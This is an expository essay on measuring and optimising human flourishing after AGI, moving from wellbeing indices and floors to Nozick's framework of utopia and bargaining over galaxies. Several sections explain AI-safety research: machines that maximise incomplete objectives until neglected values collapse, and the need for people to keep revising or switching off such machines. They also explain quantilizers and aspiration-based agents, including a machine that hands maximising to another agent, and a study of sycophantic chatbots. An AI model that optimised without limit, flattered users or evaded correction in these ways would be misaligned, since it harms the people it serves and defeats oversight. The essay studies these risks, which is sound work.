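Researchers at Harvard and Baylor universities run the Global Flourishing Study with the polling company Gallup. They plan to question the same adults once a year for five years, and in the first round they reached more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong. Participants answer two questions, on scales from 0 to 10, about each of six domains:

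- happiness and life satisfaction
- physical and mental health
- meaning and purpose
- character
- social relationships
- financial security

Tyler VanderWeele, Byron Johnson and colleagues published the first results in 2025. Indonesia had the highest average score and Japan the lowest. Across the whole sample, flourishing was fairly flat from age 18 to about 50 and then rose, whereas many older studies of life satisfaction found a dip in middle age. Richer countries tended to do better on financial security and worse on meaning. People who went to religious services every week scored higher in most countries, but a single round of answers can't show whether going to services caused the higher scores.

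All these answers are self-reports, so people who have adapted to deprivation, like Nussbaum's women in Andhra Pradesh, may score well despite having few real opportunities. National differences in how people use rating scales may also explain part of Japan's position. Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, add that surveys are expensive and too slow for companies that are already adopting AI. They also explain that VanderWeele values financial security only as a means to the other five domains. An average of all six therefore counts financial security alongside the ends it serves.

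### Return on Flourishing

In August 2026, Ruan and Teubner of Harvard's Human Flourishing Program and Bremen of the consultancy WTW proposed Flourishing Metrics, which would combine survey answers with records such as sickness absence, household debt, volunteering and air quality. The three use six dimensions of their own: physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. The spiritual dimension includes meaning and moral orientation.

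Records are faster than surveys but harder to interpret. Ruan and colleagues warn that a rise in sickness absence may mean that more workers are ill or that they find it easier to take time off. They also suggest divorce rates as an indicator of relationships, but a government could lower the rates by making divorce more difficult.

Their formulas start with one person's flourishing, *F*ᵢ, which is some unspecified function of the six dimensions. The total for a society is a weighted sum,

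*F* = ω₁*F*₁ + ω₂*F*₂ + … + ω_N*F*_N,

where the weights ω can favour people who are badly off. They also write *F* as a weighted sum of the six dimensions, with weights that add up to 1. Return on Flourishing (RoF) is then the change in flourishing divided by the resources spent:

RoF = (*F*ₜ₊₁ − *F*ₜ) / *C*ₜ.

The text specifies a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, but the formula compares only before and after. Suppose an office adopts an AI system and its workers' average score rises from 0.60 to 0.64, while similar offices without the system rise from 0.60 to 0.63. The formula would use a gain of 0.04, although the system seems to have added only 0.01.

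Dividing by cost can also favour small projects. A programme that costs £10,000 and adds 1 unit of flourishing has twice the RoF of one that costs £1 million and adds 50. Favouring the cheaper programme makes sense when money is scarce and an organisation can repeat it many times, but less so after AGI, when resources may no longer be the main limit.

Ruan and colleagues go on to suggest an objective for AI systems themselves,

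*R* = α*Π* + β*F*,

where *Π* is profit, efficiency or output. They expect β to approach 1 as AGI brings abundance, so that flourishing becomes the dominant goal.

Ruan and colleagues say that nobody has yet calibrated the framework's weights or tested it in a field trial. To show how a pilot might work, they invent a company and its figures. The company introduces AI into 2,000 jobs over twelve months, which raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12% but leaves workers with less autonomy and less meaningful work.

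### Floors and vetoes

In a weighted sum, a gain on one dimension can make up for a serious loss on another. Suppose a city can choose between two policies, and the scores below are its residents' health, relationships and financial security on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows show what happens just below and just above a floor.

| Scores | Average | Every score at least 0.4? |
|---|---|---|
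| 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.63 | No |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 1, 1, 0.39 | 0.80 | No |
| 0.41, 0.41, 0.41 | 0.41 | Yes |

The first policy has a higher average score than the second. But it scores 0.1 on one dimension, so it loses once the city requires at least 0.4 on every dimension.

Ruan and colleagues want floors like this, though they put them in a set of decision rules and not in the formulas. A company should normally expand its use of an AI system only if five conditions hold:

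- The total RoF is positive compared with not using the system.
- No important dimension falls below a threshold agreed in advance.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result doesn't depend on one particular choice of weights or measures.
- The system does at least as well as any feasible alternative.

A companion paper supplies the theory. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, defines the value of a policy or technology as the difference it makes to people's lasting capabilities to flourish, taking into account who gains and who loses. She gives no equations, because she thinks people should settle the moral choices before anyone turns them into numbers. She proposes four kinds of floor:

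- **Basic flourishing**, such as health, material security and protection from severe isolation.
- **Agency**, including freedom from manipulation and the ability to refuse or appeal.
- **Distribution**, so that small benefits to many people can't excuse severe harm to a few.
- **The planet**, meaning ecological conditions that money can't replace.

Ruan says that a society could enforce these floors with absolute limits, strict priority, vetoes or steep penalties. The choice among these methods can change which policy wins. Suppose the city subtracts a penalty from the first policy's average because it misses the floor by 0.3. If the penalty is a tenth of that shortfall, the policy still wins with a score of 0.603, but if the penalty is the whole shortfall, it scores 0.33 and loses. A veto would reject the policy however large its gains elsewhere, while under any finite penalty a large enough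 gain can outweigh the harm, unless the scale of the scores rules out such a gain.

The problem with absolute limits is that they can rule out improvements. A rule that rejects any policy leaving someone's health below a floor of 0.4 would reject a treatment that raises a man's health from 0.1 to 0.3. Ruan cites evidence that humanity has already crossed several ecological boundaries, so even doing nothing would break a rule based on the planetary floor. The city could instead forbid policies that push anyone below the floor, but it would then need another rule requiring it to help people who are already below it.

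Ruan illustrates the theory with two invented firms that use the same AI to halve the labour needed per unit of output. One dismisses workers quickly and gives most of the gains to shareholders, while the other shares the gains through shorter hours, retraining and profit-sharing. The firms have similar productivity, but the theory ranks the second higher. Like RoF, the theory has no empirical results yet. Ruan proposes tests with comparison groups and long follow-up, and says that developers should not use the theory as an AI's only reward. That advice is hard to reconcile with *R* = α*Π* + β*F* in the companion paper, although both papers warn against a score that overrides people's rights.

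### Whether anything above the floor counts

*Equality as a Moral Ideal* (Harry Frankfurt, 1987) is the best-known philosophical defence of floors. Frankfurt argued that what matters morally is that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. In his example, ten people each need five units of medicine to survive, but there are only 40 units. Sharing the medicine equally gives each person four units and all ten die, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

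This example supports a rule that gets as many people as possible to the threshold, but such a rule can neglect the worst off. Suppose the threshold is 0.4, and a clinic can raise either one patient from 0.39 to 0.41 or another from 0.1 to 0.35. The rule favours the first patient, who is already better off and would gain less.

A more general objection is that nothing above the floor then counts, so a society where everyone scores 0.41 would be no worse than one where everyone scores 1. Paula Casal (2007) separates the claim that it matters whether people have enough from the claim that nothing further matters, and only the second leads to this result. Frankfurt, who was mostly writing about money, thought a person has enough of it when he is content with what he has, or could reasonably be. Such a person may have little reason to want more money, but this reply to the objection doesn't work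 for wellbeing, because more wellbeing makes a life better by definition.

Ruan avoids the objection by allowing trade-offs above the floors. But the last of the five conditions in the companion paper requires an AI system to do at least as well as any feasible alternative, which means it must choose the best available option. The two August papers therefore limit maximising but don't replace it.

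### Scoring language models

A benchmark can penalise low scores without setting a strict minimum. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Elizabeth Hilliard and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores language models on seven dimensions and combines the scores with a geometric mean. For three scores, this is the cube root of their product. The city's second policy would score higher than its first by this measure, with 0.60 against 0.43. Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of the future also multiplies its factors, so one very low factor makes the total low.

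Hilliard and colleagues asked 28 models 1,229 questions and used other language models to grade many of the answers. The best models scored 72 out of 100, and none did acceptably well on every dimension. They were weakest on faith and spirituality, character and virtue, and meaning and purpose. These results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to the best systems of late 2026, because developers have since released much more capable models. A low score for faith also needn't be a fault in a model answering a secular user.

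The benchmark grades what a model writes, so it can't show whether the advice improves anyone's life. A 2026 experiment came closer to measuring that. According to Ruan and colleagues, Lujain Ibrahim and her co-authors assigned people to more or less sycophantic chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with meeting people in person and more likely to return to the chatbots. A company that measured only return visits would have counted the more sycophantic chatbots as a success.

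### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

A theorem describes how this can happen in general. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, imagine a world with *L* attributes that people care about, such as health, income and friendship. They give a machine an objective that mentions only *J* of them, with *J* smaller than *L*. They make four main assumptions:

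- More of any attribute makes the world better, if the others stay the same.
- Resources are limited, and raising any attribute uses some of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The objective rises with every attribute it mentions, never changes, and the machine pursues it to the limit.

Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute left out of the objective is at its lowest possible value. Suppose friendship is left out and is still above its minimum. The machine could score higher by moving a little time or money from friendship to income, so the world hasn't settled yet.

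The lowest possible value might be tolerable, and the main theorem shows when it isn't. For any level of value *u*, however terrible, the machine will eventually push the world to *u* or below if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. This holds for every incomplete objective of this kind if and only if, for each *u*, the set of possible states at least as good as *u* is compact. Roughly, this means that any state far enough away in any direction is either impossible or worse than *u*. One set of conditions that guarantees compactness includes steeply diminishing returns, so that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less value, and the added value falls towards zero.

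Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts and videos. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and limited attention means that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective. Suppose the system starts with low revenue and a contented community:

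| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Community | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Partway through, the objective and the total value have both risen. After that, the objective keeps rising while the total falls below where it started. The loss is limited here because diversity and community cannot fall below zero, but the theorem covers attributes that can fall much further.

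An incomplete index of flourishing can therefore do a lot of good if a government uses it moderately, but can be disastrous if a powerful AI pursues it without limit. Floors reduce the danger by stopping an attribute from falling very far. But a government can set floors only for attributes it has thought of, and the theorem is about the ones it left out. The problem is at least as serious for a maximising vision, because its supporters would have to write down what is valuable before they filled a galaxy with it.

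Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. The first is for the machine to keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged, so that any gain on a suitable objective is a real gain. This is hard to arrange because nobody has a complete list of those attributes. The second is for people to revise the objective repeatedly, each time naming the attributes where extra resources would currently do the most good. They prove that this helps if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't stop them from revising its objective. If the machine might be wasteful, the only way to guarantee that it does no harm is to turn it off at once. In their model, combining the two remedies eventually leads to the best possible state, so they don't show that maximising must fail when people can keep correcting the objective.

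### Choosing what is good enough

Another response is to stop aiming for the maximum. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the idea of satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people choose when they lack the time or information to find the best option. For example, someone selling a house might decide on an acceptable price, take the first offer that reaches it, and lower the price if no such offer comes. Satisficing often works very well in an uncertain world, so a maximiser could also use it as a practical method.

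Michael Slote went further in the 1980s and argued that it can be reasonable to choose less than the best even when the best is available. In *Beyond Optimizing* (1989), he describes a person who turns down a snack he would enjoy because he is fine as he is. On a view like this, a society that had achieved the common-sense utopia could reasonably stop there.

Ben Bradley (2006) objects that satisficing can permit people to prevent good things for no reason. Suppose a rescuer can save ten people with the same effort as saving eight, and saving eight counts as good enough. A simple satisficing rule allows her to leave two to die. A society that satisfices therefore needs a further principle, such as never refusing a benefit that requires no sacrifice.

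Satisficing doesn't make a machine safe either. If a designer asks it for a flourishing score of at least 0.6, the plan with the highest possible score also meets the target. A machine that tried to be as certain as possible of reaching 0.6 might keep acquiring resources long after it had probably succeeded.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a machine that avoids extreme plans by choosing at random from the better part of an ordinary range. It works like this:

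1. The designer supplies a base distribution, such as the actions that people usually take in the same situation and how often they take them.
2. The machine ranks the actions by how well it expects them to serve its objective.
3. It keeps the top fraction *q*, for instance the best 10%.
4. It picks one of those at random, with the same relative frequencies as before.

Since the machine discards everything outside the top fraction *q*, it makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was. So for any cost that is never negative,

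expected cost for the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost for the base distribution.

If people's ordinary actions cause a particular disaster one time in a million, a machine that picks at random from the top 10% of those actions, ranked by its objective, causes it at most one time in 100,000. This limit also applies to harms that nobody thought to include in the objective.

The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary behaviour it is based on, so a government that picked from the best 10% of the policies governments usually adopt could still inherit factory farming, or any other harm that most of those policies share. The bound also weakens quickly when the machine makes many choices in a row. If it quantilizes each of ten steps separately at 10%, a disastrous sequence could become up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. It could choose among whole plans instead, but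 *Informal introduction*, the opening post in *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), points out that the number of possible plans soon makes this impractical.

Quantilizers also rarely find anything extraordinary. If people would propose a brilliant plan once in a billion attempts, a 10% quantilizer picks it at most once in 100 million. Making *q* smaller can raise the chance of picking such a plan, but it also makes the quantilizer more like a maximiser. The method therefore suits a society that wants reliably good policies better than one that wants the best possible future.

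### Agents with aspirations

Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a project at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research that designs machines that have no objective to maximise. People instead give the machine an aspiration, a set of results they would accept. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of buying ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for no more than €1 each.

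With a single measure, the method is fairly simple. The machine calculates the lowest and highest results that it can expect after each possible action. Suppose a city wants an expected flourishing score of 0.6, and one policy would give 0.8 and another 0.5. Choosing the first with a probability of one third and the second with a probability of two thirds gives

⅓ × 0.8 + ⅔ × 0.5 = 0.6.

The machine then sets a new aspiration for the next situation and repeats the process. When there are several measures, it uses a region of acceptable results instead of a single number. There are usually many ways to meet the aspiration, so the designer can have the machine choose safer ones, for example by preferring actions that people normally take or that keep the results predictable.

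Dima and colleagues prove that the machine will meet any feasible aspiration, but only on average. An expected score of 0.6 could mean an even chance of 1.0 or 0.2, and 0.2 is well below the city's floor. In their framework, an aspiration can also limit the probability of an event, so the city could ask for at most a 1% chance that any resident falls below 0.4. Such a limit is more workable than an absolute veto, since almost any large policy carries a tiny risk of pushing somebody below the floor.

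The proof also assumes that the machine knows how its world works, and that the world has a finite number of states and never returns to one it has left, none of which is true of a society. In the corrected version of February 2025, Dima and colleagues still rely on simulations of small random worlds for part of their claim that the method is fast. They report encouraging early experiments with machines that learn about their world, but only for a single measure.

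An aspiration can be as incomplete as an objective. If the city leaves out friendship, the aspiration doesn't protect it, although a machine that isn't trying to maximise health and income has less reason to sacrifice friendship for them. A machine could also meet its own aspiration by getting somebody else to maximise. The *Informal introduction* acknowledges this problem but leaves it outside the project's scope. It also assumes that designers must write the decision rule directly into the machine rather than let it emerge from training. That excludes any system that consists only of a single large neural network, so developers couldn't get the guarantee just by giving a language model a more modest goal.

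## How societies could live with disagreement about the good life

Every measure, minimum standard or goal for a society's wellbeing depends on somebody's view of what a good life contains, and people disagree about that. Reformers who were sure of their view have often tried to build a whole society around it.

### The record of designed utopias

In 1825 the mill owner Robert Owen bought a village in Indiana, named it New Harmony and invited people of all kinds to live there as equals. Several hundred came, but they quarrelled about work, property and religion, repeatedly rewrote their constitution, and gave up after about two years. Owen lost much of his fortune. One member, Josiah Warren, later wrote that differences of opinion and taste had grown in proportion to the demand for conformity.

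The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, also wanted a society of equals. They emptied the cities, abolished money and forced people onto collective farms. Between 1.5 and 2 million people died from execution, hunger, overwork and disease, in a country of nearly 8 million. The two experiments turned out differently largely because people could leave Owen's community in Indiana, while the Khmer Rouge killed those who tried to escape.

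Karl Popper explained in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* why plans to rebuild a whole society tend to end in coercion. Argument alone can't settle which ideal society is best, so planners who refuse to compromise have to silence people who disagree. A government strong enough to do that rarely hears about its mistakes, because few people dare to complain. And if it changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result.

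The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin doubted that a perfect society is conceivable. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he argued that real goods conflict. Complete liberty for the strong leaves little for the weak, and strict justice may leave no room for mercy, so every society must give up some of one good to get more of another. He also thought that people who believe in a final, perfect society can justify any sacrifice, because they expect its happiness to last forever, and that people then die for a society that never arrives.

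In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill adds that many utopias, from Plato's *Republic* onwards, look dystopian now. He expects our descendants would think the same of ours.

AGI might address some of Popper's objections, since a planner could use it to predict the effects of a reform and to notice unhappiness that nobody dared to report. But a government with automated police would no longer need its subjects' cooperation, so it could keep a bad plan going much longer than the Khmer Rouge did. Better predictions wouldn't address Berlin's objection, because people with a perfect forecast of two societies, one freer and the other more equal, would still have to decide which to choose.

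### Whether reflection would end the disagreement

People might come to agree if AI helped them think. In *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought say that a surprising number of their early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of producing a great future, because he would work out what was valuable and want to bring it about.

They doubt this, because much of today's agreement comes from pressure to conform. In 1890, for example, after years of pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Their views could move much further apart as they reflect more, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but may be very far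 apart after a hundred miles.

AI advisers wouldn't necessarily resolve people's disagreements about the good life. People might choose advisers who share their outlook, as politicians do, or ignore advice they find alien. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If there are no moral facts apart from what people value, nothing leads people to the same answer. If there are such facts, they may be so strange that few people want to act on them.

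Another hope is that very rich people will run out of things to want for themselves and spend the rest on doing good. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Their current giving is weak evidence of how much people who might be millions of times richer would give. Someone could also keep wanting more for himself, such as thousands of extra years of bliss or another galaxy to own.

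MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about a world where only some people find the right view and trade with everyone else. Such a world would need arrangements that work while people still disagree.

### Many communities under one framework

Robert Nozick proposed a way to live with this disagreement in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He lists dozens of people, including Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, the Buddha and Yogi Berra, and asks whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He doesn't believe it could. He concludes that utopia should be a framework in which people are free to form communities and try out their own ideals, but may not impose them on anyone else.

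He also argues that the framework would be useful even if one society were best for everybody, because people are too complicated for anyone to design that society in advance. He prefers what he calls a filter, in which people try different communities and leave or change the ones they dislike. Some communities empty, while others grow and are copied elsewhere. This resembles Mill's experiments in living, and it requires less knowledge than design because people only need to recognise what they don't want.

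The communities themselves can be strict. A religious order could ban music and private property as long as its members had agreed to the rules and could leave.

Nozick identifies the framework with the minimal state, which protects people from violence, theft and fraud but doesn't tax the rich to support the poor. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, replies that for the old, the sick and the poor, such a state is closer to a nightmare than a dream. After AGI, almost everyone could be in their position. People with no property whose labour was worth nothing would have little to offer any community they wanted to join. The right to leave a community would help them only if they had an income or a share of the world's resources. A society could guarantee one of these and keep the rest of Nozick's idea, but it would no longer be a minimal state.

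People may stay in a community that doesn't suit them. Nozick's argument starts from a model in which people can create any world by imagining it and move there freely. If everyone in a world chooses to stay, it must be the best one by their own standards. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that this doesn't carry over to real communities, where people may stay because leaving is hard or because somebody forces them to. Cheap housing and instant translation would make moving easier, but they wouldn't help a woman who hates her community's rules but would never see her mother again if she left.

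### People who cannot leave

A community could use its freedom to raise children in misery. The members of a remote settlement might, for example, make their children work from the age of six, show them no affection and teach them that the air outside the settlement is poisonous. Unlike the adults, the children didn't choose this life and can't leave it, because they can't travel alone and don't know that there is anywhere to go.

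Nozick says somebody must ensure that children learn about the alternatives, but he doesn't say how. He recognises that a community might not want its young people to know about a place of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

The libertarian blog post *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* compares two ways to protect children from neglect. The state could require every community to provide a basic education, or it could let neglected children sue their parents or the community's leaders once they grow up. The post favours lawsuits, partly because a government could use compulsory schooling to spread its own opinions. It also argues that compulsion would rarely be necessary, because a community must trade with outsiders to survive and therefore needs to teach its children useful skills.

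That last argument fails after AGI, because machines could supply everything the settlement needed. Lawsuits would also come too late to save anyone's childhood, and a young woman who believed that the air outside was poisonous would be unlikely to sue. Stopping the forced labour would be easier, since Nozick holds that everyone has rights that no community may violate. Forbidding a childhood without affection is harder, because enforcing that rule would require inspectors and an account of what children need, so the framework couldn't stay neutral about what makes a life go well.

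Digital minds would be even easier to trap. An owner could pause or delete a mind that asked to leave, or edit out its wish to leave. A mind that got permission to go would still need someone to move its data and pay for a computer elsewhere, and the owner could keep a copy and continue to make it suffer. If the law treated these minds as software, anyone who helped one escape would be stealing. The right to leave would therefore not help them until a court decided that they had interests of their own.

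Requiring consent wouldn't protect these minds either. Nozick believed that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery, though he noted that other writers disagree. A designer could build a mind that signed such a contract in its first second of existence. Nozick could reply that the designer really made the choice, and that nobody may make certain choices for another person. But to enforce that rule, a society would have to do more than guarantee exit. It would have to regulate which minds people may create, how many copies they may run and what happens inside their computers.

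### Who can leave the enforcer

In Nozick's framework, a central authority would enforce the right to leave, stop communities from invading each other, and settle their disputes. It would have to be stronger than any community. No community could opt out of it, because one that did could treat its children however it liked. The framework therefore depends on an authority that people can't leave, even though its purpose is to let them leave any power they dislike.

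Nozick sets aside the "difficult and important problems" of controlling this authority because, he says, he has nothing to add to what others have written about federations and checks and balances. According to *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas thinks that Nozick went wrong earlier, when he rejected anarchy, and that Nozick's utopia is possible only without a state. Abolishing the authority would remove the power that nobody can escape, but it would also leave the children in the settlement with nobody to protect them.

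Existing states have the same problem to a lesser degree, because people can vote a government out, refuse to work for it or move to another country. An authority with machines for soldiers and inspectors wouldn't depend on anyone's willingness to work, and if it governed all of humanity, there would be nowhere else to go. Elections, courts and several authorities that watch each other would then have to provide all the restraint that emigration and refusal to work provide now.

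A central authority on Earth couldn't reach a colony in the Andromeda galaxy for at least 2.5 million years. The first settlers would therefore have to bring any protections for the colony's children or digital minds with them, and they would have to want to keep those protections.

### Near resources and distant ones

Nozick's framework also leaves open who gets the other galaxies. A maximiser may want all of them, while most other people have no plans for any. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay posted online, turns this difference into a proposal. Human-scale values, such as raising a family, being admired by friends or protecting a holy site, would get what is near us in space and time. Maximising values would get distant galaxies and the far future. (The essay calls the two kinds "mundane" and "exotic", and notes that most people have some of both.)

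The essay imagines the universe in layers around the Earth. The innermost layer is our present world without factory farming or extreme poverty. Further out, people live for centuries, redesign their bodies or live in simulations. The outermost layers contain minds built for the greatest possible wellbeing and, beyond them, arrangements of matter that may have no inhabitants.

A pair of formulas shows why both sides might accept this. Let *x* be the share of near resources that goes to maximising values, and *y* the share of distant resources. If each side cares 100 times as much about its own kind of resource as about the other, their scores are

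human-scale score = 100(1 − *x*) + (1 − *y*),

maximising score = *x* + 100*y*.

Either side would score 101 if it got everything.

| Division | Human-scale score | Maximising score |
|---|---|---|
| Human-scale values get everything | 101 (100%) | 0 |
| Each side gets half of everything | 50.5 (50%) | 50.5 (50%) |
| Human-scale values get what is near, maximising values what is distant | 100 (99%) | 100 (99%) |
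| The reverse | 1 (1%) | 1 (1%) |

If the two sides start from an equal split, each gains 49.5 by giving up what it cares about less. A maximiser could do even better in reality. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who count 20 billion reachable galaxies, suggest that the common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way and total utilitarians all the others. The utilitarians would then lose only one 20-billionth of what they wanted.

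The essay puts the chance of such an outcome at only about 5%. It multiplies the chances that resources go to whoever values them most (75%), that both kinds of values have comparable influence when the division happens (50%), that their holders still want different things by then (45%) and that the division lasts (30%). This treats the four as independent. The essay calls the calculation naive.

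The proposal also requires "firewalls" that stop people in the inner layers from learning about the outer ones. These are meant to keep ordinary concerns from seeming trivial beside whole galaxies of redesigned minds. But they conflict with Nozick's condition that children should know what other lives are available, and they make the right to leave nearly worthless. The author would partly make up for this by moving people to a higher layer when they die, if they would approve on reflection. Someone who lived for 80 years without knowing about the outer layers might still think she should have had the choice earlier.

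The formulas also depend on people with human-scale values hardly caring what happens far away. That seems true of empty space but may not be true of suffering. Someone who would be horrified by a camp full of tortured digital minds on Earth has the same reason to object to one in Andromeda. The trade would then need a rule against torment in every layer and an enforcer that could reach them all.

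Some people want incompatible things from the same nearby places. One commenter on *Stratified Utopia* described one person who sees wild nature as full of suffering and another who would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture. The author replied that people who hate nature for its suffering usually care about the whole universe, so they would probably accept distant resources in exchange. The author had no such answer for the Temple Mount in Jerusalem, where some people would mourn if the Third Temple were never built and others would mourn if Al-Aqsa Mosque were destroyed to make room for it.

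### What defeats a bargain

Trade works best between people who want different things, so it does little for rival maximisers. If two of them hold linear views and each thinks the other's ideal is worthless, an even split of resources gives each 50% of the value it could have had with all of them. Ten such rivals would get 10% each. A commenter on *Stratified Utopia* expected the distant layer to be divided this way among many competing views.

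Some people with rival views could do better by pursuing what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good than by splitting resources evenly. A hedonist and someone who values wisdom might agree to create beings who are both blissful and wise. If each thought such beings were 80% as good as the ideal, both would get 80% of the value they wanted instead of 50%. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would seldom work between linear views, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. Similar views can be harder to reconcile than different ones. Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and no act of worship serves both. Either of them could more easily make a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

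Very few people now want whole galaxies, which helps the minority who do. Great wealth may change that, because people who have everything else will want things they can always use more of. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists would be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population, but they could still be a small minority of that group. This is a reason to bargain early, while most people would be satisfied with a good life near home.

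Status goods cause a different problem. Two owners who each want more galaxies than the other can't both be satisfied, and neither can Bostrom's billionaires with their yachts. *Stratified Utopia* replies that people show off with expensive things, not with large amounts of matter, and that things near Earth will stay expensive because they are scarce. Rivals would also have good reason to agree on limits, since a race uses up resources and leaves the ranking much as it was. They would need a way to enforce the agreement, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that superintelligence could make contracts unbreakable.

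They worry more about threats. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If Bob agrees, he has less left for what he values, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer. Either way, by Bob's values, the world would be better if Alice didn't exist.

On views that give suffering extra weight, carrying out even a small number of threats could ruin the future. On a linear view that gives bad things ten times the weight of good ones, a civilisation that used 95% of its resources perfectly and 5% to carry out threats would score 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. If it used 10% to carry out threats, it would score 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, which is worse than extinction. Trade also fails on most bounded views that count goods and bads separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse want people to try hard to prevent such threats,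 even if that means giving up a lot, but they say they haven't studied the problem closely and aren't sure all sides would accept a legal system that banned threats.

A bargain includes only people with enough power to take part. If a few people control everything, there is less chance that any of them holds the right view. Majority rule is also risky, because a majority could ban something it cares little about but a minority values enormously.

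Some people who worry about extinction still favour concentrating power, arguing that a single authority could stop everyone else from building dangerous weapons or AI. In an interview with 80000_Hours (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill calls this "not an insane view" but disagrees. He thinks any one actor probably has the wrong moral view, and that the people who win absolute power are often cruel, giving Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. They also stop hearing from equals who might correct them.

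### Whether to aim at one's own ideal

Because bargains can fail in so many ways, a maximiser might seek as much power as possible for her own ideal. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer with a calculation. They suppose that people's values would never converge, and that with a billionth of the world's power she can expect a future worth one hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if she ruled. If she spent her life gaining a hundred times as much power, that fraction might rise to a millionth.

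Now suppose many kinds of beings would converge on the same values under good conditions. If survival again leads to a future worth 10% of the best one, raising the chance of survival by only one part in 100,000 would add 0.00001 × 0.1, which is also a millionth. They think a dedicated person could do better than that without seeking power, so she should act mainly as if values might converge.

They acknowledge that the calculation doesn't apply to somebody who could multiply her power enormously. That exception covers the people who matter most here, such as the head of a company about to build superintelligence.

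Another objection does apply to them: aiming at one's own ideal is uncooperative, in the way that betraying a partner is in the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone benefits if people work together to prevent extinction, but each group can do better by leaving that work to others and trying to make AGI serve its own values. If utilitarians, nationalists and several religions all do this, nobody prevents extinction and they all lose. They could all support a future of free and happy people, even though few of them would rank it first. The objection is weaker if one group is certain to win whatever the others do, but then its members would be imposing their utopia on everyone else, which Popper and Berlin warned against.

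### Waiting before choosing

A society could also put off choosing an ideal. Popper's alternative to utopian planning, piecemeal engineering, is mainly a method for avoiding disasters. Governments deal with the most urgent evils one at a time, through reforms small enough to reverse. The futurist Kevin Kelly later used the word "protopia" for a society that gets a little better each year, with no final state in view. He was mainly describing how progress happens.

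MacAskill sees a lot in favour of fixing one problem at a time but thinks that it isn't enough for the arrival of superintelligence, when many huge problems will come at once. In his view, it doesn't help people decide whether to speed up AI or slow it down, and it may tempt them to take quick benefits at the expense of the long run. That seems a little unfair to Popper, who cared a great deal about being able to undo mistakes. A reformer who followed him would therefore have a strong reason to avoid anything irreversible.

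The long reflection, which MacAskill and Ord have promoted, is a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can debate what the best society would be. Viatopia is a broader idea. MacAskill defines it as an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be, and the long reflection is one form it could take. He compares it to the education of a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do with her life. It would secure goods that are useful for almost any aim:

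- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technology
- the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

It would also need ways to choose its direction. People would keep many futures open, think about their values, and debate in a setting where better arguments tend to win. They would make decisions in ways that help everyone get what they value, and the arrangement would have to be hard to overturn. MacAskill calls this list provisional. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he compares the aim to that of the American Constitutional Convention, which settled how people would make decisions and left them free to experiment.

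Supporters of the good-life vision and maximisers could both accept most of this list. They might still disagree about what to do in the meantime, because a cautious society would delay cures for people already ill.

Waiting can also settle the outcome by accident. To wait safely for centuries, humanity would have to control dangerous technology everywhere and stop anyone from claiming distant galaxies. That would probably take a world authority, and setting one up is the kind of large and perhaps irreversible decision that people wanted time to think about.

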